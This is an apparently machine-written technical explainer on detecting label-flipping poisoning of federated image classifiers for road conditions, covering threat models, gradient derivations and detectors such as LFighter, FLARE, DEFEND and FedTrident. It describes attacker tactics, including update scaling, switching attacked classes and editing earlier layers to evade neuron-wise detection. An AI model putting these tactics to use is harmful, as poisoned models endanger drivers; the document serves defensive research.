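# Detecting poisoned updates in federated learning by neuron-wise magnitudes and clustering: methods and evidence

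## Federated learning and targeted label-flipping attacks

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many participants hold and do not share. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameters to a coordinator, which combines them. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, lists uses including next-word prediction on Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating at the Chinese bank WeBank. Because the raw data stays private, the coordinator cannot check what anyone trained on.

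The detectors of 2025 and 2026 were developed for one application, classifying road conditions from car cameras. A vehicle that recognises standing water ahead can slow down or adjust its traction control in time. *DEFEND* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) simulates 100 vehicles jointly training a model to sort road images into six classes: dry, wet, water, fresh snow, melted snow and ice. Thirty of the vehicles are malicious. Before training, each relabels its "water" images as "dry" without changing the images. A car that runs the finished model may then mistake a flooded road for a dry one and not slow down.

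This is a targeted label-flipping attack. The true class, "water", is the source class, and the false label, "dry", is the target class. Together they form the attacked pair. The opposite flip, from dry to water, would make cars brake unnecessarily, which harms traffic flow more than safety.

### One training round

The participants are called clients, the coordinator is called the server, and the model the server sends out is called the global model. A round of training runs as follows, with numbers from the DEFEND simulation.

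1. The server picks 20 of the 100 clients at random, the cohort, and sends them the global model's parameters, w.
2. Each client k trains on its own images. It passes through them three times and moves the parameters in small steps that reduce the model's error.
3. The client returns its trained parameters, wₖ. The difference Δₖ = wₖ − w is the client's update.
4. The server forms the next global model as a weighted average, w + Σ qₖΔₖ, where the weights qₖ add up to one.

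A training run has 60 such rounds. Federated averaging (FedAvg), the standard method, weights each client by the size of its dataset. Liu and Papadimitratos give every client the same weight, 1/20, because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by claiming to have a huge dataset.

With 30 malicious clients in 100, a cohort of 20 contains six on average. Consider a single parameter that links the look of standing water to the score for "dry", and suppose that each of the 14 honest clients lowers it by 0.10. If the six malicious clients each raise it by 0.10, the average change is (14 × −0.10 + 6 × 0.10) / 20 = −0.04, so the parameter still moves in the right direction, but at less than half the speed. If they each raise it by 0.40, the average is (−1.4 + 2.4) / 20 = +0.05, and the parameter moves the wrong way although 70% of the cohort is honest. This reversal happens once each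 malicious client raises the parameter by more than about 0.23, or 2.3 times the honest change. Poisoned updates can well exceed that ratio late in training, when the model already recognises water, because correctly labelled images then produce little error while every falsely labelled image produces a large one.

Malicious clients can make up half or more of a round's cohort even when they are a minority of all clients, because six per round is only an average. If the server has excluded nobody, about 3 rounds in 100 draw at least ten malicious clients, which is half of the cohort, so about two such rounds are expected in a run of 60.

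### Kinds of poisoning

Label flipping is one of several ways to corrupt a shared model. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Sagar, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker falsifies training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker edits the parameters directly. Either kind can be targeted at particular inputs or untargeted, meant to ruin the model in general.

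A backdoor attack adds a hidden trigger to some training images and gives those images a false label. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a stop sign with a particular sticker, which a self-driving car reads as a speed limit. The model behaves normally without the sticker, so a test on clean images does not reveal the attack. Label flipping needs no trigger and affects every image of the source class, so a test on clean images of that class can reveal it.

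Untargeted attacks can poison the data, by relabelling examples at random, or the model update, by sending random noise or reversing the sign of the honest update. These attacks lower overall accuracy, so the operator has a good chance of noticing them before deployment. An attacker can also manipulate parameters directly to amplify another attack. For example, if the server averages updates from 20 clients with equal weights, a client that multiplies its update by 20 cancels the division by 20, and its full change enters the global model.

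Liu and Papadimitratos concentrate on label flipping because it is easy to carry out, requiring no knowledge of the model and no extra computing power on the vehicle. But their threat model also lets malicious vehicles run modified training software, which an attacker could use to edit parameters directly. From the server's side, the two attacks differ little anyway, because falsified data also results in altered parameters, as Sagar and colleagues point out.

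### The threat model

A threat model lists what the attacker can and cannot do. *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025), which introduced the detector FLARE, gives the most detailed one for this setting. It assumes that the server is trustworthy and that attackers cannot influence which clients it selects. Attackers see only their own data and cannot take over honest clients, but they coordinate and agree on the attacked pair of labels in each round. They make up fewer than half of all clients. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) keeps this limit, while the DEFEND paper allows exactly half.

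Malicious vehicles hold valid credentials. Some joined with bad intent, and malware may have taken over others later. Encryption and digital signatures can therefore verify which client sent an update, but not whether the labels behind it are correct. The server never sees those labels. In practice they would come from driver feedback or annotation tools, so some honest clients will also have mislabelled images.

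Attackers may also mount a dynamic attack, switching their source or target class between rounds. For example, Liu and Papadimitratos describe vehicles that first relabel "water" as "wet", which looks similar, and only later as "dry". The DEFEND paper calls such attackers adaptive, but that word is better kept for attacks designed with knowledge of the detector, which are a harder test. In a mixed attack, malicious clients pursue different goals or use different kinds of poisoning in the same rounds. All of these attacks stay within the limits above because none requires access to the server or to other clients' data.

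### Why honest updates look unusual

If client data were independent and identically distributed (IID), with every client holding a random sample of the same pool of images, honest updates would resemble one another and a poisoned one would stand out. Road images are non-IID because a car in the mountains photographs snow, while one in a dry region may never photograph standing water.

An honest vehicle that has driven only on dry roads can send an update that resembles an attacker's. Training on its images raises the model's score for "dry" and lowers its score for "water". An attacker that has relabelled all its water images as dry also trains on many "dry" labels and no "water" labels. The server cannot see the images that distinguish the two. A detector that flags any update that differs from the average may therefore discard the honest vehicle's update, along with updates from honest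 vehicles that hold most of the rare images of ice.

Simulations usually create this unevenness with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. Each client draws its own mix of classes from it, and a parameter, α, sets how uneven the mixes are. With six classes, the average share of each is 16.7%, and the standard deviation of a share is √(5 / (36(6α + 1))). That gives about 5 percentage points at α = 10, 14 points at α = 1 and 29 points at α = 0.1. FLARE, DEFEND and FedTrident use α = 1 by default, which makes every possible mix equally likely. Nearly one client in five then has more than half of its images in a single class, and about one in twenty has less than 1% in the source class. A malicious client with so few source-class images has almost nothing to relabel, so its update is barely poisoned.

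Zhang and colleagues used a Dirichlet split with α set to 0.5 and found that uneven data generally weakens defences. They scored each defence against data poisoning by adding the share of accuracy it preserved to one minus the attack's success rate, so a perfect defence scores 2. The best defences scored about 1.8 on IID data and about 1.6 on non-IID data. Even this test is narrow, because a Dirichlet split changes only the mix of classes. Real vehicles also differ in cameras, lighting and label quality, and the benchmark lists differences in features and data quality as underexplored.

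### Measuring an attack and a defence

The usual measures come from a confusion matrix, a table that counts test images by their true class and the class the model assigned. The following made-up example shows results for three classes and 1,000 test images after an attack that flipped water labels to dry.

| True class | Classified as dry | Classified as wet | Classified as water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
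| Dry | 470 | 25 | 5 | 500 |
| Wet | 20 | 360 | 20 | 400 |
| Water | 40 | 10 | 50 | 100 |

Source recall is the share of source-class images that the model classifies correctly, here 50/100 = 50%. The attack success rate is the share of source-class images that it assigns to the target class, here 40/100 = 40%. Global accuracy is the share of all images that it classifies correctly (those on the diagonal), here (470 + 360 + 50) / 1,000 = 88%.

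If the model had classified 85 of the water images correctly and only 5 as dry before the attack, with the other rows unchanged, its global accuracy would have been 91.5%. The attack would then have lowered source recall by 35 points but global accuracy by only 3.5, because water makes up a tenth of the test set. An operator who watched only global accuracy could attribute the drop to an ordinary bad run.

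The measured results follow the same pattern. In the FLARE experiments, Liu and Papadimitratos trained ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, on the six friction classes without a defence. The attack lowered global accuracy from 86.03% to 81.95% and source recall from 76.74% to 50.77%, and raised the attack success rate from 6.40% to 45.59%.

Source recall and attack success rate are percentages of the same images, so they cannot add up to more than 100%. Several rows for defended models in the FLARE results exceed this limit. For example, with the FoolsGold defence, the same network has a source recall of 53.24% and an attack success rate of 57.78%. Those two numbers cannot come from one confusion matrix, or from averaging both measures over the same set of matrices. The undefended figures quoted above stay within the limit.

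All three measures count every error equally, whether the model classifies ice as melted snow or as dry road. FLARE and FedTrident therefore add a safety-weighted accuracy. They order the classes by danger and count an image of class i classified as class j (e/2)^|i−j| times in the denominator, where e is Euler's number, about 2.718. A correct answer has weight 1, an error of one class 1.36, and an error of two classes 1.85. In the example above, this accuracy drops from 88.4% to 82.6%, a larger drop than in global accuracy. But the weights are symmetric, so classifying a dry road as water gets the same weight as the reverse, although the attack was chosen because the two errors are not equally dangerous.

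These measures describe the finished model, and two others describe the detector. The detection rate is the share of poisoned updates that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign updates that it flags. If a detector flags five of the six poisoned updates in a cohort and two of the 14 benign ones, its detection rate is 83% and its false positive rate is 14%, and one poisoned update remains among the 13 that the server averages. The DEFEND and FedTrident papers don't include either rate among the metrics they define. Good source recall is only indirect evidence of good detection, because a model can recover from some missed updates and tolerate the loss of some benign ones.

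### The defences used for comparison

New detectors are normally compared with the same handful of older methods. Zhang and colleagues describe how each works.

- FedAvg averages all updates and makes no attempt at defence.
- Krum keeps a single update, the one with the smallest summed squared distance to its nearest neighbours, and discards the rest.
- Trimmed mean takes each parameter separately, drops a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values, and averages what remains.
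- Median takes the middle value of each parameter.
- FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose accumulated output-layer updates point in very similar directions, on the assumption that attackers with a common goal resemble one another more than honest clients do.
- FLAME clusters updates by direction to remove outliers, shortens those that are unusually long, and adds random noise to the result.

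Most of these defenses depend on honest clients being both numerous and alike. In the earlier example, with 14 honest values of −0.10 and six poisoned values of +0.40, the median is −0.10 and the attack fails completely. When the honest values differ, as they do on non-IID data, the six poisoned values are still the highest, so the median falls between the tenth and eleventh of the 14 honest values instead of in their middle. Trimmed mean shifts in the same direction, because cutting six values from each end removes all the poisoned values but also the six honest values furthest from them. The wider the honest values spread, the larger the shift. Krum avoids the averaging problem by picking one client's update, but even when that client is honest, Krum discards what the other 13 honest clients learned.

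Uneven data is less of a problem for FoolsGold because it makes honest clients more diverse, but FoolsGold compares the whole output layer, including the parameters for classes that no one has attacked. Krum, trimmed mean, median and FLAME use all the model's parameters. Neuron-wise detectors compare only the parameters that feed the scores of the two classes involved in the attack.

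## Theory: why flipped labels change particular output neurons

The earlier layers of an image classifier turn an image into a list of numbers called activations. The last layer has one output neuron per class, which uses these activations to compute a score for that class. The score for class i is oᵢ = wᵢ·a + bᵢ, where a is the vector of activations, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and bias (a constant) of neuron i. Relabelling an image changes only the correction that training then makes to the model, because the image's activations and scores don't depend on its label.

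### The gradient of an output neuron

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(oᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ). The label is a vector y with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, L = −Σ yᵢ log pᵢ, which is minus the logarithm of the labelled class's predicted probability.

If c is the labelled class, inserting the softmax formula gives L = −o_c + log Σⱼ exp(oⱼ). The first term has derivative −1 with respect to o_c and 0 with respect to every other score. The second term has derivative pᵢ with respect to oᵢ. Adding the two gives ∂L/∂oᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ. Since oᵢ = wᵢ·a + bᵢ, the gradient is (pᵢ − yᵢ)a for the neuron's weights and pᵢ − yᵢ for its bias. Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient, so the weights change by −η(pᵢ − yᵢ)a, where η is the learning rate.

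Suppose a three-class model receives an image of class 1 and predicts p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). An attacker relabels the image as class 3.

| Output neuron | Predicted probability | Factor pᵢ − yᵢ, true label | Factor pᵢ − yᵢ, false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (source) | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Class 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Class 3 (target) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

A negative factor means the step raises the class's score for this image. With the true label, training raises the source score a little and lowers the other two. With the false label, it lowers the source score by more than twice that amount and raises the target score nine times as much as training with the true label would lower it. The false label therefore changes both the size and the sign of the corrections to the source and target neurons, while the correction to the neuron for class 2 stays the same.

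The false label always adds 1 to the source neuron's factor, subtracts 1 from the target neuron's factor and leaves the others unchanged, regardless of the model's predictions or the number of classes.

In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) used this derivation to build a detector now known as LFighter. Earlier defences such as FoolsGold had also examined the output layer. One of them looked only at the source class's weights, but it needed to be given that class or to try every class in turn. According to Jebreel and colleagues, this earlier work did not analyse why those parameters should reveal an attack.

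### From one image to a client's update

A client trains on hundreds or thousands of images, and their corrections add up. Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, worked out the sum for the opposite purpose, a privacy attack in which a curious server infers the labels of a client's data from its update. In one training step, the expected change in the bias of neuron j is

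(η / B) × (Nⱼ Σₙ Sⱼₙ − Σₙ Nₙ Sₙⱼ), with both sums over the classes n other than j.

Here B is the number of images, Nⱼ is the number labelled j, and Sₙⱼ is the average probability the model wrongly gives to class j on images labelled n. Images labelled j raise the neuron's bias in proportion to the model's error on them, while all other images lower it in proportion to the probability the model wrongly gives to j.

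In this example, three clients have 300 images each, and the model assigns probability 0.9 to the true class of every image and 0.05 to each of the other two classes. The table shows how much the first step changes each bias, before multiplication by η/300.

| Client | Dry (target) | Wet | Water (source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 100 images of each class | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious, same images, water relabelled as dry | +100 | 0 | −100 |
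| Honest, 300 images of dry road | +30 | −15 | −15 |

For the balanced honest client, the upward and downward corrections cancel. Relabelling 100 images then moves the two biases by exactly 100 each, in opposite directions. The honest client with only dry roads shifts these biases in the same directions, but less than a third as far. This happens because, without images of a class, training only pushes that class's weights away from the images the client does have, as *MAP* (2024) describes in its study of clients with missing classes.

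Weight updates contain information that bias updates lack, because each correction to the weights is a multiple of the image's activations. The attacker moves the "dry" weights towards the activations of water images, while the honest dry-road client moves them towards those of dry images. The direction of the weight update can therefore distinguish two clients whose biases change alike, if the model already represents the two kinds of image differently.

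The flipped label leaves the correction to the class 2 neuron unchanged only in the first step. In the example with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), suppose the step size is such that each score changes by the negative of its factor. After one step, the model gives class 2 a probability of 0.14 if it trained on the true label and 0.22 if it trained on the false one, so the second correction to that neuron differs. The malicious client's corrections also shrink as its copy of the model learns the false label. Its factor for the target neuron goes from −0.9 to about −0.68 after one step, so three passes through the data do not triple the signal.

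The server receives only a client's total parameter change, which Jebreel and colleagues divide by the learning rate to estimate the client's gradient. If the client takes several local steps, this gives the sum of many gradients, each calculated on a slightly different model. Momentum, which carries part of one step into the next, further weakens the relationship between the update and the gradient. Chen and Vikalo warn that under such optimisers the two are generally not proportional.

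### The opposed-objectives argument

Honest clients train the model to give images of the source class a high probability for that class and a low one for the target class, while malicious clients train it to do the reverse. Both train it toward the same outputs for images of all other classes. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that the errors of the source and target output neurons stay large as the shared model improves, while those of the other output neurons shrink. They expect updates for the source and target neurons to have larger magnitudes than updates for other neurons, and the angle between an honest and a malicious client's updates to be wider at those two neurons.

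The conflict persists even after the global model stops moving. Suppose that a share f of all source-class images carries the false label and that the model cannot tell these images from the others. Without a defence, the loss on source-class images is lowest when the model gives probability f to the target class and 1 − f to the source. With f = 0.3, the factor at the source neuron is then −0.3 for each correctly labelled image and +0.7 for each relabelled one. Weighted by the number of images, these factors cancel, so the global model stops moving. The individual updates continue, however, because the average size of the factor is 2f(1 − f), or 0.42. A server that adds up the lengths of the updates therefore still measures a large movement at the source and target neurons, since lengths cannot cancel.

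How large each side's updates are depends on what the global model has learned. These are the factors for one source-class image, in the order source, other, target:

| State of the global model | Prediction p | Factors, true label | Factors, false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33, −0.67) |
| Honest labels learned | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.98, 0.01, −0.99) |
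| Poison absorbed | (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | (−0.95, 0.05, 0.90) | (0.05, 0.05, −0.10) |

At the start of training, the honest and flipped labels produce factors of the same length but different directions. Once the model has learned the honest labels, the malicious clients send the large updates, whereas the honest clients send them if the model has learned the flipped labels. A large neuron-wise magnitude therefore indicates that clients label a class differently, but not which clients are malicious.

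Work on mislabelled data outside federated learning supports the middle row. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) trained a ResNet-34 network after flipping 40% of the labels at random. The network first learned to predict the true labels, even for many of the mislabelled images, and later memorised the false ones. The paper also proves that, in a simple linear model, the factors of correctly labelled examples shrink during the early phase while those of mislabelled examples grow. In federated learning, a minority of clients hold the false labels and all clients restart from the same global model each round, so the timing may differ.

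Jebreel and colleagues also tracked the magnitudes during federated training. They used IID data from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and moderately uneven data (a Dirichlet α of 1) from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Whether 10% or 30% of clients were malicious, the magnitudes for the attacked pair stayed above those of the other neurons.

### Why the full update hides the signal

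ResNet-18, the network in the CIFAR-10 experiments, has about 11 million parameters. Each output neuron has 513, so the attacked pair of neurons holds fewer than one in 10,000 of the network's parameters. False labels also change the earlier layers, but the errors from all output neurons mix there. Jebreel and colleagues add that early layers mostly extract features common to all classes, and that most parameters in such networks are redundant.

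One experiment measured the effect by comparing two updates from a single client with IID CIFAR-10 data. The client trained once on correct labels and once with all its cat images relabelled as dogs.

| Part of the update | Length, correct labels | Length, flipped labels | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69.19° |
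| Source and target neurons | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other output neurons | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

Flipping the labels nearly tripled the length of the update at the attacked pair of neurons and rotated it by more than 90 degrees. The updates at the other eight neurons also changed, as expected from the coupling over several local steps, but by much less.

If the last two rows of the table together make up the output layer, their squared lengths should add up to the square of its length. That gives output-layer lengths of 60.0 and 92.2, but the table reports 72.94 and 100.23. The paper also does not explain why the full update is about 4,800 times as long as its output-layer part when the labels are correct. A component that large and nearly identical in both updates would force the angle between them towards zero, however much flipped labels changed the other components. The first row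 is therefore weak evidence for how much the rest of an ordinary update masks the effect of flipped labels. A much smaller shared component could still mask it. If the two updates for the attacked pair shared a remainder only 1,000 units long, the angle between them would fall from 115° to about 4°, and their total lengths would differ by 0.2%.

Plots of whole cohorts show the same tendency. Jebreel and colleagues used principal component analysis, which projects vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. With a small MNIST model of 22,000 parameters and IID data, good and bad updates separated whichever parameters were plotted. With ResNet-18 and IID data, the full updates overlapped, but the output layer and the attacked pair still separated. With ResNet-18 and uneven data, only the attacked pair separated reasonably clearly. Liu and Papadimitratos report a similar result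 in the FedTrident paper, using another projection method. These are visual comparisons of selected examples, and choosing the attacked pair's parameters to plot requires knowing the attack.

### FL-Defender and backdoor attacks

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer (2022), in *FL-Defender*, start from the same gradient but keep the whole last layer instead of two neurons, and try to suppress the neurons unrelated to the attack. For each client, they calculate the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between its last-layer gradient and every other client's. They then use principal component analysis to compress each client's list of similarities to two numbers. A poisoned update should have an unusual pattern of similarities even if its raw gradient looks ordinary.

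A test on 20 ResNet-18 updates, four of them poisoned, plotted each update's length and its angle to the centre of the group. For label flipping on IID data, neither the full updates nor the raw last-layer gradients separated the poisoned updates, but directly compressed last-layer gradients and similarity patterns both did. On non-IID data, only the similarity patterns worked. The last layer therefore contains the signal, but unrelated neurons and differences between honest clients can hide it.

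Their analysis treats a backdoor attack as a special case of label flipping, in which the attacker changes the label only when the image contains the trigger. Early in training, a global model shaped mostly by honest clients still predicts the true class for images with the trigger. The factors for those images are then the same as under ordinary label flipping.

A backdoor attack leaves a weaker signal because the attacker also trains on clean source-class images with correct labels. Suppose an attacker has 100 source-class images and the model gives each a probability of 0.9 for the source class. Relabelling all of them lowers the source neuron's bias by 90 units, in the units of the earlier table. If the attacker adds a trigger to only 20 images and relabels those, the 20 lower the bias by 18 units and the 80 clean images raise it by 8. The net drop is 10 units, a ninth of the drop from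 relabelling all 100. In the tests of Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, backdoored updates remained hard to tell apart from honest ones on uneven data, even by their similarity patterns.

The comparison also fails once the model has learned the trigger. Honest clients counteract label flipping by training on ordinary source-class images, but they have no images with the trigger, so their training doesn't directly counteract the backdoor. The lasting conflict that the opposed-objectives argument relies on is therefore largely absent.

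### What the derivation leaves open

The derivation compares the same client with and without false labels, using the same images and model. A server cannot make this comparison because it receives one update from each of many clients with different data.

The formula does not guarantee that the attacked pair has the largest total magnitude in the cohort, which is the criterion the detectors use to identify it. Liu and Papadimitratos justify this criterion for FLARE by arguing that honest and malicious clients share the same objectives for the other neurons, which therefore change less. But clients with the same objectives can make large updates. If the model still gives only 0.75 to the true class on images of a difficult class, each image has a factor of 0.25 at that class's neuron, and little cancels these factors when an honest client holds mostly such images. By comparison, relabelling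 one source-class image in ten produces an average factor from the conflict, 2f(1 − f), of only 0.18.

In the CIFAR-10 measurements, the attacked pair moved less per neuron than the other eight when the labels were correct (about 16.5 against 19.6), but about twice as much when they were flipped (45.6 against 23.3). If every honest client sent the first update and every malicious client the second, a rough calculation suggests that the pair would overtake the average of the other neurons only once malicious clients exceeded about 12% of the cohort. Some of the other neurons may lie above that average, which would raise the threshold. But the magnitudes tracked during training show that the pair can also stand out at 10%, so the threshold depends on the data and the stage of training.

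Euclidean length also discards the sign, which carries half of the signal, or all of it when the model is untrained. FedTrident therefore adds a measure of how much clients' updates differ in direction.

The formula does not imply that honest clients form one cluster either, because their updates vary with the data they hold. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of uneven data in federated learning, warns that removing outliers to stop label flipping can therefore flag honest clients. In the plots of Jebreel and colleagues, malicious clients resemble one another more closely than honest clients do, but this does not follow from the gradient.

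In Jebreel and colleagues' most extreme test, each of 100 clients held examples of only one digit, and four of the ten clients with sevens relabelled them as ones. The honest updates formed a separate cluster for each digit, and the four poisoned updates lay close to the cluster of honest clients with ones. Most honest clients had no sevens, so their training also lowered the score for seven. This made the attackers' change to the source neuron, for seven, less conspicuous than their change to the target neuron, for one. They concluded that such data requires a different clustering procedure.

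Finally, the derivation assumes that malicious clients falsify only their labels and otherwise train as instructed, with the server's loss function and settings. The formula need not hold for an attacker who can edit the parameters. A class score is the product of weights and activations, so changing the earlier layers to give water images the activations of dry ones would cause the same misclassification without changing the parameters of either output neuron.

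## How the detectors infer the attacked classes

Flipped labels mainly affect the output neurons of the source and target classes, but the server is not told which two neurons those are. With n classes there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. That is three pairs for the three-class road-unevenness task, 15 for the six-class friction task, and 351 for a 27-class task that combines friction, material and unevenness.

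The server cannot narrow down the attacked classes by checking which classes the model already confuses. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) tested three label flips on CIFAR-10. In most settings, flipping airplanes to birds reduced source-class recall more than flipping dogs to cats, even though the unpoisoned model mistook only 16 airplanes for birds and 200 dogs for cats.

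### Searching class by class

Tolpegin and colleagues also proposed a defence that starts from a suspected source class. For each client, the server subtracts the global model from the returned parameters and keeps only the changes at that class's output neuron. It pools these changes over many rounds, rescales every parameter to the same mean and variance, and uses principal component analysis to reduce each client's change to two numbers. On a plot of these numbers, malicious updates should form a separate group.

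If the server does not suspect a particular source class, it repeats the procedure for every class. Each run covers all possible target classes for one source class, so ten classes require ten runs. The algorithm ends with the plot, so someone must judge whether it shows two groups and which one is malicious.

Pooling updates across rounds makes even a rarely selected attacker visible. In the experiments, the server drew five of 50 clients each round. With 2% malicious clients, there was one attacker, whom the server would select in about one round in ten. From round 10 to round 200, the server collects about 950 updates, about 19 of them from the attacker, and these formed a visible group. However, the tests used only IID data, and pooling works best if attackers keep the same source class. An attacker who changed it every few rounds would leave only a few poisoned updates in each plot.

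### Choosing the pair automatically

LFighter infers the attacked classes without needing a suspect. For each client, it measures how much each output neuron changed. On IID or moderately uneven data, it sums these magnitudes across the cohort and takes the two neurons with the largest sums as the attacked pair.

When each client holds only one class, LFighter instead picks the two largest magnitudes separately for each client. Jebreel and colleagues observed that the largest one marks the client's own class. This follows from the gradient, because the factors pᵢ − yᵢ of all output neurons add up to zero for any image. If every image has the same label, the correction to that label's neuron is therefore minus the sum of the other corrections. In networks such as ResNet-18, the activations are never negative, so the other corrections cannot cancel one another, and the labelled class's neuron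 moves at least as far as any other in the first step.

A malicious client that holds only sevens and relabels them as ones therefore changes the neuron for ones the most, just as an honest client with ones does. If the model has learned to recognise sevens, the neuron for sevens changes the second most. In this extreme case, the larger of the two changes identifies the target class.

The server must first decide which version to use. Jebreel and colleagues suggest plotting the extracted gradients, asking clients which classes they hold, or reading the signs of the clients' bias updates. Malicious clients can lie about their classes, and the signs are reliable only for clients with very few classes. The balanced honest client in the earlier example held all three classes, but its bias change was zero at all three neurons.

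FLARE, by Liu and Papadimitratos, applies the cohort-wide version to road-condition models, using two convolutional networks and DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer. It omits LFighter's division by the learning rate, but this omission doesn't affect the ranking if all clients use the same rate. FLARE has no separate version for clients with a single class.

### The rule in DEFEND

DEFEND uses the same rule, and its paper writes the rule out in full. In each round, the server does the following.

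1. For each client k in the cohort and each output neuron l, it subtracts the global model's parameters from the client's: Δₖ,ₗ = wₖ,ₗ − wₗ.
2. It calculates the Euclidean length of each difference, ‖Δₖ,ₗ‖ = √(Σᵢ Δ²ₖ,ₗ,ᵢ), where i runs over the parameters of neuron l. This is the neuron-wise magnitude.
3. It adds up the magnitudes over the cohort: Mₗ = Σₖ ‖Δₖ,ₗ‖.
4. It takes the two neurons with the largest sums as the attacked pair.

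The server then passes each client's parameter changes at these two neurons to the clustering step. The calculation takes little compute because it uses only the output layer. With ResNet-18, six classes and 20 clients, it involves about 62,000 numbers, compared with more than 200 million in the full updates.

Step 2 has to come before step 3 because changes in opposite directions would otherwise cancel, and the neuron where these opposing changes are largest could appear almost unchanged.

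The server repeats the inference in every round, so attackers cannot escape it simply by switching to another pair. Liu and Papadimitratos present this as an advantage of DEFEND. However, if the global model has absorbed some of the earlier poison, honest clients will still make large corrections to the old target neuron after a switch. The rule also cannot cover several pairs attacked at once, because it always keeps exactly two neurons.

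### How uneven data misleads the rule

In an example with 14 honest and six malicious clients, each honest client moves every neuron by 1, while each malicious client moves the attacked pair by 2 and every other neuron by 1. A factor of two is a moderate assumption, since flipped labels nearly tripled the magnitude at the attacked pair in the CIFAR-10 measurement. Over all 20 clients, the magnitudes sum to 14 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 26 for each neuron of the attacked pair and 20 for every other neuron, so the rule finds the right pair.

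Now suppose ice is a difficult class and unevenly distributed, so that honest clients move its neuron by 1.5 on average. Its sum rises to 14 × 1.5 + 6 × 1 = 27, which is more than 26. The rule then selects ice and only one of the two attacked classes.

Detection is still possible after an error of this kind, because the clustering step still receives the changes at one attacked neuron. But half of its input reflects differences in how much ice appears in honest clients' data. The rule misses both attacked neurons only if two unattacked neurons rank above them. This cannot happen in the three-class unevenness task, where any two neurons include at least one attacked neuron.

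The margin for error is smaller when fewer clients in the cohort are malicious. If m of n clients are malicious and they move the attacked pair r times as far as honest clients do, an unattacked neuron overtakes the pair once honest clients move it, on average, more than 1 + m(r − 1)/(n − m) times as far as they move the pair. With 20 clients and r = 2, the limit is 1.43 if six are malicious and 1.11 if two are. In the latter case, an error occurs if honest clients move an unattacked neuron just over a ninth farther than the pair.

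Taking the median magnitude instead of the sum would reduce the influence of a few honest clients with unusual data, but it would also hide the attack. In the example, the median magnitude at the attacked pair is 1 because most of the cohort is honest. The server has to use a measure that a minority can shift, so a few honest clients with unusual data can shift it too.

It is unclear how often these errors occur in practice. The metrics that the designers define for LFighter, FLARE, DEFEND and FedTrident describe the trained model, and none measures how often the inferred pair was correct. The closest evidence is LFighter's record of magnitudes during training, in which the attacked pair's magnitudes stayed larger than those of the other classes, but that record does not cover road images.

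### The angular factor in FedTrident

FedTrident adds a measure of disagreement in direction. For each output neuron, the server calculates the mean change over the cohort, μₗ, and then the cosine similarity between each client's change and this mean. The cosine is 1 for two changes in the same direction, 0 for changes at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The angular inconsistency is one minus the average cosine:

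Iₗ = 1 − (1/n) Σₖ cos(Δₖ,ₗ, μₗ).

The server multiplies each neuron's summed magnitude by (1 + Iₗ) and selects the two neurons with the highest scores. If all clients agree, Iₗ is 0 and the score equals the summed magnitude. In theory Iₗ can approach 2, which would make the score nearly three times the summed magnitude.

In the example, suppose malicious clients move the attacked pair in the opposite direction to honest ones. The mean change is (14 − 12)/20 = 0.1 in the honest direction. The 14 honest clients have a cosine of 1 with this mean and the six malicious clients −1, so the average cosine is 0.4 and I = 0.6. For the other neurons, the example uses I = 0.2, which means clients deviate from the mean by roughly 37 degrees.

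| Output neuron | Honest magnitude | Malicious magnitude | Sum (DEFEND) | I | Score (FedTrident) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water (source) | 1 | 2 | 26 | 0.6 | 41.6 |
| Dry (target) | 1 | 2 | 26 | 0.6 | 41.6 |
| Ice | 1.5 | 1 | 27 | 0.2 | 32.4 |
| Wet, fresh snow, melted snow (each) | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 24.0 |

The angular factor moves ice from first place to third, and the server finds the right pair. The directions do not have to be exactly opposite for this to work. In the CIFAR-10 measurement, the angle between the honest and the poisoned update at the attacked pair was 115 degrees. With this angle, I would be about 0.43 and the score about 37, still higher than the score for ice.

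The factor also helps when malicious clients move the attacked pair no further than honest clients do, as may happen early in training. All the sums would then be 20, so the DEFEND rule could not distinguish the neurons. With I = 0.6 on the attacked pair and 0.2 elsewhere, the scores would be 32 for the attacked pair and 24 for the other neurons.

When the two sides nearly cancel, the mean change has almost no length, so its direction is unstable or undefined. Liu and Papadimitratos set I to 0 in this case. The next table shows the effect of increasing the malicious magnitude, with all other assumptions unchanged.

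| Malicious magnitude on the pair | Sum | Mean change | I | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 0.10, honest direction | 0.6 | 41.6 |
| 2.33 | 28 | 0 | set to 0 | 28.0 |
| 2.5 | 29 | 0.05, malicious direction | 1.4 | 69.6 |

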